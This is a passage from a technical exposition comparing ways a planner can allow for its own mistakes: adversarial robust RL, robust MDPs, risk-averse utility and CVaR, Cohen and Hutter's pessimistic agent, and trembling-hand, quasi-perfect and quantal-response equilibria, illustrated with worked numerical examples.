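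More recent tests are less favourable to the 2019 training method. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, compared it with their own method, which doesn't train a separate adversary. Their program learns one set of values in the usual way and a second set that assumes the most harmful small change to every later action. It uses a roughly equal mixture of the two to improve its policy, and when they would adjust the policy in opposite directions, it removes the conflicting part of each adjustment. The table gives average scores on four walking and hopping tasks. Every column except the third is for agents built on TD3, a successor to DDPG, and the column for the 2019 method shows whichever of its two models scored higher.

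| Task and test condition | Ordinary training | 2019 adversaries | Training with random noise | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, no changes | 5,548 | 705 | 5,330 | 6,228 |
| Ant, random changes | 5,447 | 439 | 4,766 | 5,793 |
| Walker2d, no changes | 3,953 | 2,616 | 3,830 | 4,725 |
| Walker2d, random changes | 3,925 | 2,571 | 3,790 | 4,713 |
| Hopper, no changes | 3,155 | 2,865 | 2,887 | 3,618 |
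| Hopper, random changes | 2,145 | 2,830 | 2,814 | 3,433 |
| HalfCheetah, no changes | 9,745 | 1,461 | 11,167 | 12,088 |
| HalfCheetah, random changes | 8,985 | 1,390 | 10,485 | 11,036 |

The 2019 method kept nearly all of its score on Hopper when random changes began, while ordinary training lost about a third. On the other three tasks, it scored so low before the changes that its steadiness was of little use. These low scores contradict the finding of Tessler and colleagues that their training helped even without interference. The underlying learning algorithm may explain some of the difference, since they compared their method with DDPG.

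The newer method had the highest average in every row of the table, and it also did best against the most damaging changes to the robot's actions that Nie and colleagues could find. On Ant, those changes reduced the score to 719 with ordinary training and 2,853 with the newer method. But the newer method also led when nothing changed the robot's actions, so part of its advantage must come from better learning in general. Its scores fell on all four tasks when Nie and colleagues left out the step that removes conflicts, which suggests that how a program combines caution with ordinary performance matters as well as how cautious it is. Standard errors of several hundred points make some of the smaller gaps uncertain.

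### The price of assuming the worst

The ten-step example shows how far random and adversarial slips can differ. In the original version every slip was fatal, so an adversary had nothing to add. Suppose now that the agent slips on 4% of its choices, that half of these slips are harmless, and that it can't tell in advance which half. If V′ is the value of the state at the next choice, an average over the slips gives

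V = 0.96 V′ + 0.04 × (½ V′ + ½ × 0) = 0.98 V′

Over ten choices, going on is worth 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, which is more than the sure 0.8, so the agent should go on. An adversary would make every slip fatal. Each choice would then multiply the value by 0.96, so going on would be worth 0.96¹⁰ = 0.665 and the agent would take the sure 0.8.

If half the slips really are harmless, the agent loses only 0.017 by making the cautious choice. The loss is larger when fewer slips are fatal, as the next table shows for an error rate of 4%.

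| Share of slips that are fatal | True value of going on | Effect of taking 0.8 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.961 | loses 0.161 |
| 25% | 0.904 | loses 0.104 |
| 50% | 0.817 | loses 0.017 |
| 75% | 0.737 | gains 0.063 |
| 100% | 0.665 | gains 0.135 |

The worst-case planner assigns going on a value of 0.665 in every row. It is the right planner for an agent that can't rule out the last row and can't accept the risk of being wrong about it. But knowing roughly what mistakes the agent usually makes would often be enough to decide, because going on is better whenever less than about 55% of the slips are fatal. The worst-case planner never uses this information, even when the agent has it.

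### Guarding against an uncertain world

Most research on worst-case planning leaves the agent's own conduct alone and concerns errors in its model of the world. A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of possible ones. The objective, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, is to find the policy with the best result in the worst MDP that the sets allow, which amounts to a game between the agent and an opponent who picks the probabilities. The value of a state is

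V(s) = maxₐ min over p of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)]

where p ranges over the set of possible probabilities for taking a in s.

In *Robust Online Planning with Imperfect Models*, Rostov and Kaisers build each set from the distributions within a chosen distance of an existing estimate, much as CAR-MCTS did on the frozen lake. The worst distribution in the set moves as much probability as it can to the next states with the lowest values. If the distance is zero, the set contains only the estimate, and the planner is an ordinary one. Suppose that in the ten-step example the agent never slips, but its equipment fails on an estimated 1% of actions and the true figure could be as high as 3%. An ordinary planner values going on at 0.904, while a robust planner uses the 3%, values going on at 0.737, and takes the 0.8 instead.

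The equation works backwards from the end, like Bellman's. This requires an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Otherwise, the planner could not find the worst case one state at a time, because the opponent's choice in one state might limit its choices in another. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) uses a weaker version, which keeps the states independent but lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

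Rectangularity can make a planner far too pessimistic. Suppose the agent uses a different tool at each of the ten steps and knows that exactly one is worn, but not which one. The worn tool fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, so going on succeeds with probability 0.9. A planner that treats the steps separately has to allow for a worn tool at every step, which gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so it turns down an option worth 0.9 for a sure 0.8. The same thing would happen to an agent with one weak spot among its ten choices. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012), which Tessler and colleagues cite as an extension to linked uncertainties, dropped the assumption that everything can go wrong at once.

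Another complaint about robust planning is that it considers only the worst case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's plans, so there is no reason to expect the worst possible wind every time. The paper's goal is therefore to find policies that have the highest worst-case value and are not dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under all the possible probabilities and better under some.

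This improvement is useful when several policies tie in the worst case. Suppose the equipment's failure rate could be anything up to 100% and the sure payoff were 0. A worst-case planner would be indifferent, since going on might also yield 0. But going on can never do worse and will usually do better, so the new requirement makes the agent go on. If the sure payoff were 0.01 instead, the agent would have to take it, however likely the equipment was to work perfectly, because the method never gives up worst-case value for a better average.

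Robust MDPs have also become practical for larger problems. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much experience an agent needs to learn a robust policy while it acts. The bound does not depend directly on the number of states or actions, which matters for problems with too many states to list.

Such a planner still takes the maximum over its own actions at every later step, however cautious it is about the world. In chess, the rules are certain and programs already assume that the opponent will find the best reply, so robust planning adds no further caution and the planner values a winning sacrifice as a certain win. In the ten-step example, the planner values going on at 1 if the world is fully predictable.

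Tessler and colleagues prove that their first model is itself a robust MDP, because each policy the adversary might follow produces one possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. A planner can therefore use existing robust methods to guard against its own slips, as long as the uncertainty sets include them. A general safety margin is a poor substitute, because it makes the planner cautious where the world is hard to predict, and the agent's own choices may be hardest to predict elsewhere.

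### Disliking risk

A planner can also leave its probabilities alone and change how it judges the results. Pimentel and Brem (1994), in *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, scale every final outcome to a value V between 0 and 1 and convert it to a utility

U = V^(1−R)

where R, the robustness factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. The planner then maximizes average utility. At R = 0 utility equals value, and the planner is indifferent to risk. As R rises, poor outcomes gain utility relative to the best one, so the planner becomes more willing to settle for a moderate result. With R = 0.5, for example, an outcome worth a quarter of the maximum has half the maximum utility.

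Pimentel and Brem tested this on a robot arm stacking slippery blocks. Each of the five blocks had a worth from 1 to 5, and the score was the sum of each block's worth times its height in the stack. At the start, block 1 stood on block 4, block 3 on block 2, and block 5 alone on the table, for a score of 19. Picking up, stacking and unstacking each succeeded with probability 0.72, and the planner looked six actions ahead.

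With R = 0.5, the plan first moved block 1 onto block 3, then block 5 onto block 1, and finally block 4 onto block 5. If all six actions succeeded, the score was 51, but block 5 reached its place only on the fourth action. With R = 0.6, the plan put block 5 straight onto block 1, which took two actions, and then added the two blocks worth fewer points. Its maximum score was 43. The chance that six actions in a row succeed is only about 14%, so both plans also included steps to take after a failure.

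| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over 10,000 runs | 32.06 | 31.50 |
| Standard deviation | 9.67 | 6.82 |
| Highest possible score | 51 | 43 |

The more cautious plan had an average score less than 2% lower, a spread about 29% smaller, and a lower chance of finishing below 23. This trade-off looks favorable, but it comes from one starting arrangement and two settings of R, so it doesn't show how much caution usually lowers the average score. In other problems, a small increase in R might change nothing, or it might make the planner choose a much worse plan.

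R measures an attitude to risk, not how often anything fails. In the ten-step example, the outcomes 0 and 1 keep their utilities, while the utility of the sure 0.8 rises to 0.894 when R = 0.5. If the planner allows for a 4% slip rate, with half the slips harmless, continuing has an average utility of 0.817, so it takes the sure 0.8. Any R above about 0.095 is enough to make it switch from continuing to the sure payoff. But a planner that expects to make no mistakes gives continuing a utility of 1, which is higher than the utility of the sure payoff at any permitted R, so it continues even if it is very risk-averse.

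Another measure, used in finance, is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average payoff in a chosen worst share of cases. If the agent allows for its slips, it fails on 18.3% of its attempts at the ten steps. The worst 50% of attempts therefore include all the failures and some successes, and their average payoff is 0.634. The worst 10% are all failures and average 0. Since the sure payoff is 0.8 in every case, an agent that judges by CVaR goes on only if the worst share it averages over is at least about 91% of cases.

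CVaR lies between averaging and assuming the worst. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) draws on a theorem about a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Each measure equals the average payoff after an adversary has changed the probabilities within fixed limits. For CVaR over the worst 50% of cases, the adversary can at most double the probability of any outcome. Doubling 18.3% gives a failure rate of 36.6%, and the average payoff is again 0.634. Looser limits bring the measure closer to the worst case.

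Sharma and colleagues warn that some common formulas for penalizing risk, including those that weigh the average against the variance, can lead to absurd choices. Suppose an agent scores options by subtracting half the variance from the average, and someone offers it a free ticket that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability. The average is 50 and the variance is 2,500, so the ticket scores −1,200. Having no ticket scores 0, so the agent turns the ticket down. This is a dominated choice because the ticket could never have left the agent worse off.

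Sharma and colleagues built a planner that assigns a probability to each of several possible models of the world and guards only against the risk of not knowing which one is true. A doctor, for instance, may not know how a new patient will respond to a drug. The planner repeatedly lets an adversary shift probability towards the models under which the current plan does badly, then uses tree search to improve the plan. Sharma and colleagues consider ordinary robust MDPs too conservative for such problems, because a robust MDP gives a far-fetched model as much influence as a likely one.

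An agent could use the same method for doubts about itself. The agent in the earlier example is either careful (right 99% of the time) or sloppy (right 80%). After ten correct choices, it is careful with probability 0.89, and going on is worth 0.82 on average. If an adversary doubles the probability that the agent is sloppy, from about 11% to 21%, going on is worth 0.735, and the agent takes the 0.8 instead. A full worst-case planner would ignore the ten correct choices and use only the sloppy model, under which going on is worth 0.107.

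Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a pessimistic agent that also uses its beliefs to decide which bad cases to consider. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. A higher threshold includes less probable models and makes the agent more cautious. Because this pessimism would discourage it from trying anything new, the agent can let a trusted mentor act in its place. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while it defers less and less often. They also prove that, under an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that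 has never happened before.

This pessimism is about the environment. If every model on the agent's list agrees about the rules of the ten-step example, the agent has nothing to be pessimistic about and continues, as the standard planner does. An agent could lower its estimate of the value of continuing by adding models in which its chosen actions sometimes fail, but someone must anticipate those slips first.

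### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with the earlier ones. In the last column, the agent slips on 4% of its choices, half of those slips are harmless, and the agent knows everything else about the ten-step example. The figures in brackets are the values each method assigns to continuing.

| Method | What it treats as uncertain | Average or worst case | What it needs to know | Choice in the ten-step example |
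|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planning | Results of actions | Average | Transition probabilities | Go on (1) |
| Slip-adjusted planning | Results and the agent's own actions | Average | How often it slips and towards which actions | Go on (0.817) |
| Rollouts with a self-model | Results and the agent's own actions | Average | A predictor of its later choices | Go on, if the predictor is accurate (0.817) |
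| Adversary who takes over | The agent's own actions | Average over whether it slips, worst case over how | Error rate | Take 0.8 (0.665) |
| Adversary who nudges | Every action's exact size or direction | Worst case | The adversary's share of each action | Not applicable, because the choices aren't continuous |
| Robust MDP | Transition probabilities | Worst case | The set of possible probabilities | Go on (1) |
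| Risk-averse utility, R = 0.5 | Results of actions | Average utility | Transition probabilities and R | Go on (utility 1), or take 0.8 if it also counts slips |
| CVaR, worst 50% of cases | Results of actions or models of the world | Average over the worst cases | Probabilities and the share of cases to count | Go on (1), or take 0.8 if it also counts slips (0.634) |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | Models of the world | Worst case among the more probable models | A probability for each model and a threshold | Go on (1) |

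## Guarding against one's own slips in games

In worst-case planning the adversary is imaginary, but in a game the other players are real and make mistakes too. A player who doubts her own reliability can therefore compare it with theirs, and she may find reason to leave a task to someone else even if she is able to do it well. Game theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a rational player should ever do this.

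### Selten's trembling hand

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own plan. A plan covers every situation in which the player might have to choose, including situations that never arise if everyone follows their plans. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) shows why covering those situations causes trouble, using a game that Reinhard Selten presented as a story about a chain store and a possible competitor. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 3. If it enters, the store can fight, which leaves both with 0, or give way, which gives the competitor 3 and the store 1.

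The competitor's "stay out" and the store's "fight any entry" form a Nash equilibrium. The competitor would get 0 by entering, and the store loses nothing by planning to fight, because it never has to. But the threat is not credible, since the store would do better to give way if the competitor entered.

In 1965 Selten proposed that the plans should form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a complete game by itself. This test fails when players don't know which position they are in. Suppose the competitor can enter in two ways and the store can't see which one it used. The two resulting positions form an information set, a group of positions that the player who has to move can't tell apart. The store's decision then no longer begins a separate game, so the test doesn't apply, although the threat is as empty as before. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) gives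 an example of this kind.

Selten published a stricter test in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He supposed that at every information set h the player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability εₕ, and that some unspecified psychological mechanism then picks her action. If she intends to take action c with probability s(c), she actually takes it with probability

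(1 − εₕ) s(c) + εₕ σₕ(c)

where σₕ(c), the chance that a mistake produces c, is above zero for every available action. Mistakes at different information sets are independent, and their probability doesn't depend on what the player intended. The test then runs as follows:

1. Give every player an error model of this kind.
2. Find plans in which every choice is the best one available, given the plans and the possible mistakes at all other information sets.
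3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller error probabilities.
4. If the plans settle down as the errors shrink to zero, the plans they approach are a perfect equilibrium.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one, provided that players never forget what they have known or done.

In the chain-store game, the competitor now sometimes enters by mistake. If this happens 1% of the time, planning to fight lowers the store's average payoff by 0.01 compared with planning to give way. The store therefore plans to give way, and the competitor enters on purpose because it can now expect a payoff of nearly 3.

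Selten wanted to rule out empty threats, and occasional mistakes that lead players to places they didn't mean to reach are enough to do that. But step 2 also makes each player allow for her own later mistakes. Selten expressed this through the agent normal form, which assigns a separate agent to make the decision at each of a player's information sets. All of these agents receive the player's payoff, so her aims don't change between decisions, unlike those of the person who signs up for a course on Monday and prefers to skip the work on Tuesday. But as van Damme explains, a player who plans one decision this way need not assume that she fully controls the later ones, because her other agents may make mistakes even though they share her aims.

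For a single player who always knows where she is in the game, the first two steps give the same choices as the slip-adjusted Bellman equation. That equation has no counterpart to the last two steps, in which the errors disappear.

### An easy task and a pointless risk

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, use two small games to show what happens when players account for their own trembles. In a story version of the first, Ann can keep an easy task or hand it to her colleague Ben, and whoever has it can do it right or wrong. Each gets 1 if the task is done right and 0 if it is done wrong.

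If Ann would get the task wrong with probability ξ and Ben with probability η, keeping it is worth 1 − ξ and handing it over is worth 1 − η, so Ann should hand it over whenever η is less than ξ. With ξ at 2% and η at 1%, for example, she compares 0.98 with 0.99. If both rates fall to a hundredth of that, she compares 0.9998 with 0.9999, and handing over is still better however small the errors become, as long as both rates shrink in this proportion. Handing over is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium. Keeping the task is part of another, because Selten's definition requires only that the plans be optimal under some sequence of shrinking errors, and in a different sequence Ben errs more often than Ann.

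The objection to handing over comes from comparing whole plans:

| Ann's plan | If Ben would do it right | If Ben would do it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the task and do it right | 1 | 1 |
| Hand it over | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the task and do it wrong | 0 | 0 |

The first plan never does worse than the second and sometimes does better, so handing over is dominated. Many game theorists had wrongly assumed that perfect equilibrium excluded such choices. Blume and Meier quote Jean-François Mertens, who could hardly believe it when he saw the mistake in a book by Selten and John Harsanyi, who credited it to his own paper with Elon Kohlberg.

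The second game has one player. She can take 1 now, or go on to a later choice where the right action yields 1 and the wrong one yields 0. This is the ten-step example cut down to one step, with the sure payoff raised from 0.8 to 1. A standard planner is indifferent, since both options are worth 1. A player who allows for any chance of a slip takes the 1 now, which is also what the player does in every perfect equilibrium.

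*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) analyzes the same game. If the player goes on with probability p and then chooses wrongly with probability q, her expected payoff is 1 − pq. Suppose that at each choice she makes the move she didn't intend 1% of the time. If she aims to take the sure payoff, she loses it only when she makes both mistakes, so her average is 0.9999. If she aims to go on, her average is 0.9901.

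Her plan also has to cover what she does after going on by mistake, which should be to take the right action. Ganzfried points out that an algorithm can miss this. As the errors shrink to zero, so do the probability of going on and the probability of going on and then choosing rightly, and the later choice can't be worked out from two zeros. The algorithm has to divide the second probability by the first before it lets the errors shrink to zero. That ratio then approaches 1.

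So allowing for one's own slips stops the lone player from taking a risk that gains her nothing, but it can lead Ann to choose a dominated plan.

### Mertens's voting game

Ann's game has one perfect equilibrium in which she keeps the task, and a defender of Selten could recommend that one. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, described a game where this defense fails. Each player has a plan that dominates their other plans, but no perfect equilibrium has both players using their dominant plans.

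Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, explain the game as a vote. Two players agree on how a certain social decision should go, but they have to settle who will make it. Each votes for one of the two:

- If both vote for the same player, that player decides.
- If each votes for the other, the good decision takes effect automatically.
- If each votes for himself or herself, a fair coin picks the player who decides.

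The player who decides doesn't learn whether the votes or the coin gave them that role. Both players get 10 from the good decision. After a bad one, the player who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1.

Let Ann and Ben be the players again. If Ann votes for herself and would decide correctly, she gets 10 unless Ben votes for himself and would decide wrongly. In that case the coin gives her 10 or 1, an average of 5.5. If she votes for Ben instead, she gets the same 10 in every other case but only 1 in that case. Voting for herself and deciding correctly therefore dominates voting for Ben, and the same is true for Ben with the roles swapped.

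Now let e be the probability that Ann would make the wrong decision by mistake, and f the same probability for Ben. Ann's own mistake costs her 10 and Ben's costs her 9, so her expected payoffs are:

| Ann's vote | Ben votes for himself | Ben votes for Ann |
|---|---|---|
| For herself | 10 − 5e − 4.5f | 10 − 10e |
| For Ben | 10 − 9f | 10 |

If Ben votes for Ann, Ann does better to vote for Ben, because then nobody has to decide and so nobody can decide wrongly. If Ben votes for himself, Ann does better to vote for him whenever her chance of deciding wrongly is more than 0.9 times his. So if Ann is at least as likely as Ben to decide wrongly, she should vote for him whatever he does. Likewise, if Ben is at least as likely as Ann to decide wrongly, he should vote for her. One of these must be true, so at every stage of Selten's test at least one player votes for the other. This remains true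 as the errors shrink, so every perfect equilibrium includes a dominated vote.

The argument relies on the deciding player not knowing how the choice fell to her, which gives her one information set and so a single error rate. If she did know, her error rate could depend on whether the votes or the coin had picked her, and some combinations of rates would let both players vote for themselves. The argument also relies on Selten's test applying the same error model to everyone's calculations, so Ann and Ben can't each believe that the other is clumsier.

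Voting for each other is dominated, but both players do better when they both do it. If both decide wrongly 2% of the time and both vote for themselves, each expects 9.81. If they vote for each other, each expects 10, or about 9.99 if their ballots also go wrong 2% of the time.

### Counting only other people's slips

Mertens preferred a concept that Eric van Damme had proposed in 1984. Hillas and Kohlberg explain the difference by describing two ways to understand a tremble. On Selten's view, players actually make mistakes, and it may not be possible to think coherently about a game in which they can't. On the other view, a tremble stands for a player's slight uncertainty about what the other players will do. She has no such uncertainty about her own plan, so there is no reason to add trembles to it.

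In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player makes the best choice at every point in the game, assuming that the other players may tremble but that she will follow her own plan from then on. She must do this even at points she could have reached only through her own earlier mistake, and there too she assumes she won't make another.

Ann now values keeping the task at 1 and handing it over at 1 − η, so she keeps it. In the voting game, her own error rate e no longer appears in the table. If Ben votes for himself, Ann's voting for herself is worth 10 − 4.5f to her, and voting for him is worth 10 − 9f. If he votes for her, both are worth 10. She therefore votes for herself, and Ben votes for himself.

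In general, no player in a quasi-perfect equilibrium uses a dominated plan. Mertens thought this made it "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson have since used quasi-perfect equilibrium to derive a stricter solution concept from axioms, according to Pimienta and Shen (2010) in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*.

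But the lone player who could take 1 immediately has no opponents, so there are no trembles for her to consider. She values continuing at 1 as well, so a quasi-perfect equilibrium allows her to continue. Blume and Meier find this odd. They ask why she should risk a mistake, if mistakes are not completely impossible, when she could have the same payoff at once.

Her choice to go on is also dominated, though in a different sense from Ann's. As whole plans, "take 1" and "go on and choose rightly" are equally good. But if a separate agent makes each decision, going on is dominated for the first agent, who gets 1 for certain by taking it and either 1 or 0 by going on, depending on what the second agent does. Ann's decision to hand over the task is not dominated in this sense, because her later agent might be the one who gets it wrong.

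In perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, Blume and Meier's compromise, each player adds trembles of size η to the other players' choices and trembles of size ξ to her own later ones. The definition holds η fixed while ξ shrinks to zero, then lets η shrink too. Each player therefore treats her own slips as possible but infinitely less likely than the other players'.

If η is 1% and ξ is one in a million, for example, Ann keeps the task because she is far more likely than Ben to do it right. In the voting game, she votes for herself. The lone player still takes the 1, because even a one-in-a-million chance breaks a tie. Blume and Meier prove that every finite game in which players forget nothing has such an equilibrium, and that no such equilibrium includes a dominated option in either sense.

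| Concept | Whose slips a player counts | Easy task | Take 1 or go on | Voting game | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Everyone's, including her own | Keep it or hand it over | Take 1 | At least one player votes for the other | Dominated choices by separate agents |
| Quasi-perfect | Only other players' | Keep it | Either | Both vote for themselves | Dominated whole plans |
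| Perfect quasi-perfect | Everyone's, but her own are infinitely rarer | Keep it | Take 1 | Both vote for themselves | Both |

The compromise cannot satisfy Selten's definition in every game. In the voting game, for instance, no equilibrium is both perfect and quasi-perfect.

It also requires the players to hold conflicting beliefs. In the voting game, Ann must regard herself as infinitely more reliable than Ben, and Ben must believe the reverse. If the trembles stand for real error rates, at least one of them is wrong. Blume and Meier accept that players will see themselves differently from how others see them. They suggest extending the idea to groups whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders, such as people who act for the same organization.

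### Why the concepts usually agree

For nearly all payoffs, the three concepts rule out the same dominated choices, and perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria coincide. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that, for nearly all payoffs, perfect equilibria are the same as sequential equilibria, a less demanding concept in which each choice must be optimal given the player's beliefs about where she is in the game. Pimienta and Shen proved the same for quasi-perfect equilibria. Since every perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium is quasi-perfect, it too is usually perfect.

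"Usually" here means that the exceptions form a lower-dimensional set, like a line on a sheet of paper, in the space whose coordinates are the payoffs at the end of each path through the game. A point chosen at random will almost never fall in that set. For example, if doing the task herself earned Ann 1.01 instead of 1, she would keep it under all three concepts, because small enough trembles could not outweigh the extra 0.01, and if it earned her 0.99, she would hand it over under all three.

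However, the agreement is little evidence of how often real slips matter, because the trembles shrink to zero and so can only break ties. In the ten-step example, every concept in the table recommends going on, because (1 − ε)¹⁰ approaches 1 as ε shrinks, eventually exceeding 0.8. But an agent that slips on 3% of its choices should take the 0.8, since 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.74. A planner with a real error rate should therefore use that rate in the second step of Selten's test and stop there, without continuing to the limit.

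Even very small error rates may be too large for the limit to be a good guide. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025) prove that when three players all want the same outcome, the errors may have to be doubly exponentially small, roughly 1/2^(2ⁿ), before the players' strategies are sure to be close to a perfect equilibrium.

Exact ties are also more common than one would expect from the theorems. In the theorems, the payoff at the end of each path can vary independently, but two paths often lead to the same result. Ann and Ben care only whether the task is done right, so keeping it and handing it over are tied whenever both lead to that result.

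According to Ganzfried, efficient algorithms exist for computing both perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. An algorithm also exists for a one-sided version of quasi-perfect equilibrium in which only the opponent may tremble. That version suits a program that executes its moves reliably but plays against people who sometimes slip.

### Is it irrational to hand over the task?

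The case against perfect equilibrium is that a rational player never chooses a dominated plan. Keeping the task and doing it right is at least as good for Ann as handing it over, whatever Ben does, so the risk that she will slip seems a poor reason to hand it over.

But if Ann sometimes slips, she can't simply choose to do the task right. She can choose to keep it and try. van Damme points out that the normal form, the table that lists whole plans, assumes that each player can control her own actions completely. If Ann gets the task wrong 4% of the time and Ben 1% of the time, a table of what each of them can actually choose looks like this:

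| Ann's choice | Ben tries to do it right | Ben tries to do it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the task and try to do it right | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Hand it over | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Neither option dominates the other. Handing the task to Ben gives Ann the higher expected payoff, because he would also get 0 if he did it wrong and so has no reason to. Her critics judge a plan by what it would achieve if she carried it out, as possibilists do with Professor Procrastinate, while Ann, like an actualist, takes into account what she would actually do.

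The charge of irrationality therefore fails when Ann's error rate really is higher than Ben's. It is stronger when she has no evidence of that. Perfect equilibrium allows her to hand over the task under any error model in which she is more likely to slip than Ben, even if she has done the task a thousand times without a mistake and he has never tried it. With that record, handing over would be a bad choice because her error model is wrong.

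The two alternatives err in the opposite direction. Both require Ann to keep the task even if she has a long record of getting it wrong 4% of the time and Ben's error rate is only 1%. Her record has no bearing in quasi-perfect equilibrium, and perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium defines her slips as infinitely rarer than his. Disregarding her own slips is reasonable if the trembles represent her uncertainty about Ben's intentions, but it lowers her expected payoff by 0.03 if they represent mistakes. In the voting game, where both players decide wrongly 2% of the time, it lowers each player's expected payoff by about 0.18.

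Ann does have one good reason to favour herself, which is that she knows her later self will share her aims, while Ben may not. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he secretly wants the task to fail. Handing it over is then worth 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941, which is less than the 0.96 she can expect from doing it herself. With these error rates, keeping the task is the better choice if that chance is just over 3% or higher.

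## How often an agent errs, and where

Whether Ann should keep the task depends on how often she gets it wrong, which in practice she would have to estimate from experience. Any planner that forecasts slips also has to build its error model from experience, and it has to find out whether one slip makes the next more likely.

### Building and testing an error model

The simplest error model uses a count of past failures. If Ann has done the task 25 times and failed once, her best estimate is 4%, but her record is consistent with true rates from about 0.1% to 20% (a 95% confidence interval). Over ten steps, an agent with the lower rate would succeed 99% of the time and one with the higher rate about 10% of the time. Forty failures in a thousand tries would narrow the range to about 2.9% to 5.4%. That would be enough to decide the ten-step example, since every rate in that range is above the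 switching point of 2.2%.

One tests an error model by checking its predictions against choices that weren't used to build it. If the model gave each choice in a group a 10% chance of a slip, the agent should have slipped on about a tenth of them. A model that passes this test is calibrated. But a model that predicts 4% for every choice can be calibrated and still be of little use, because it doesn't distinguish safe positions from dangerous ones.

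Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who investigates allegations of cheating at chess, models the mistakes an honest player would make. His model uses the values a chess program gives each move at increasing search depths to estimate the probability that a player will choose it. *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (Regan, 2024) reports that the model's predictions match how often players find the program's best move. Beginners find it less than 40% of the time, and the best players in the world no more than 60%. Counting every other move as an error would give a world champion an error rate of at least 40%, but most of those moves barely weaken the champion's position.

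### Slips that grow rarer as they grow costlier

The uniform error model used in most of the ten-step calculations and in the cliff walk makes every wrong action equally likely. Economists often prefer a model in which costly mistakes are rarer. In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player correctly anticipates how often the others will err. The usual version gives the probability of action a by the softmax rule

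P(a) = exp(λ Q(a)) / Σ exp(λ Q(b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number λ measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0. The last column of the table has the same total error rate but splits it equally between the two wrong actions.

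| λ | Chance of the 10 | Chance of the 9 | Chance of the 0 | Average value | Average if slips are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 0.5 | 62.0% | 37.6% | 0.4% | 9.58 | 7.91 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | almost 0 | 9.88 | 9.34 |

In the middle row, the agent fails to choose the best action 38% of the time but loses 0.42 on average. A planner that used the correct error rate but assumed uniformly random errors would predict an average loss of 2.09.

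McKelvey and Palfrey extended the model in 1998 to games with several moves. As in Selten's test, a player treats her later self as a separate player, but the later self's mistakes follow the softmax rule and do not shrink to zero. For a single planner, the extended model reduces to the slip-adjusted calculation with softmax probabilities.

In the ten-step example, the softmax rule predicts more errors at early choices than at late ones. If λ is about 3.48, the error rate is 3% at the tenth choice, where the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. At the first choice, the right action is worth only 0.62 because the agent could still err at any of the next nine, and with less at stake, the error rate is 10.4%. Going on is then worth 0.556, compared with 0.737 if the error rate were 3% throughout. The agent errs more early on because it expects that it may err later, and these early errors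 further reduce its chance of finishing.

The value of λ also depends on the units of payoff. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a planner that estimates λ from small bets and applies it to large ones will predict far fewer mistakes, which may or may not be accurate for the agent in question. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that the wider theory, which allows formulas other than softmax, can fit any behaviour in a one-shot game unless one restricts it in advance. A good fit to past choices is therefore weak evidence, and the planner should check its λ on new ones.

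Game theorists have a stricter way to make serious mistakes rare. In 1978 Roger Myerson defined proper equilibrium, which refines Selten's concept by requiring that if one action is worse than another, the player chooses it at most ε times as often, where ε again shrinks to zero. With ε at 1% and the three actions above, the action worth 9 can be at most a hundredth as likely as the action worth 10, and the action worth 0 at most a ten-thousandth as likely. These limits depend only on how the actions rank, so they would be the same if the actions were worth 10, 9.99 and −50, whereas the softmax rule would make the first two almost equally likely.

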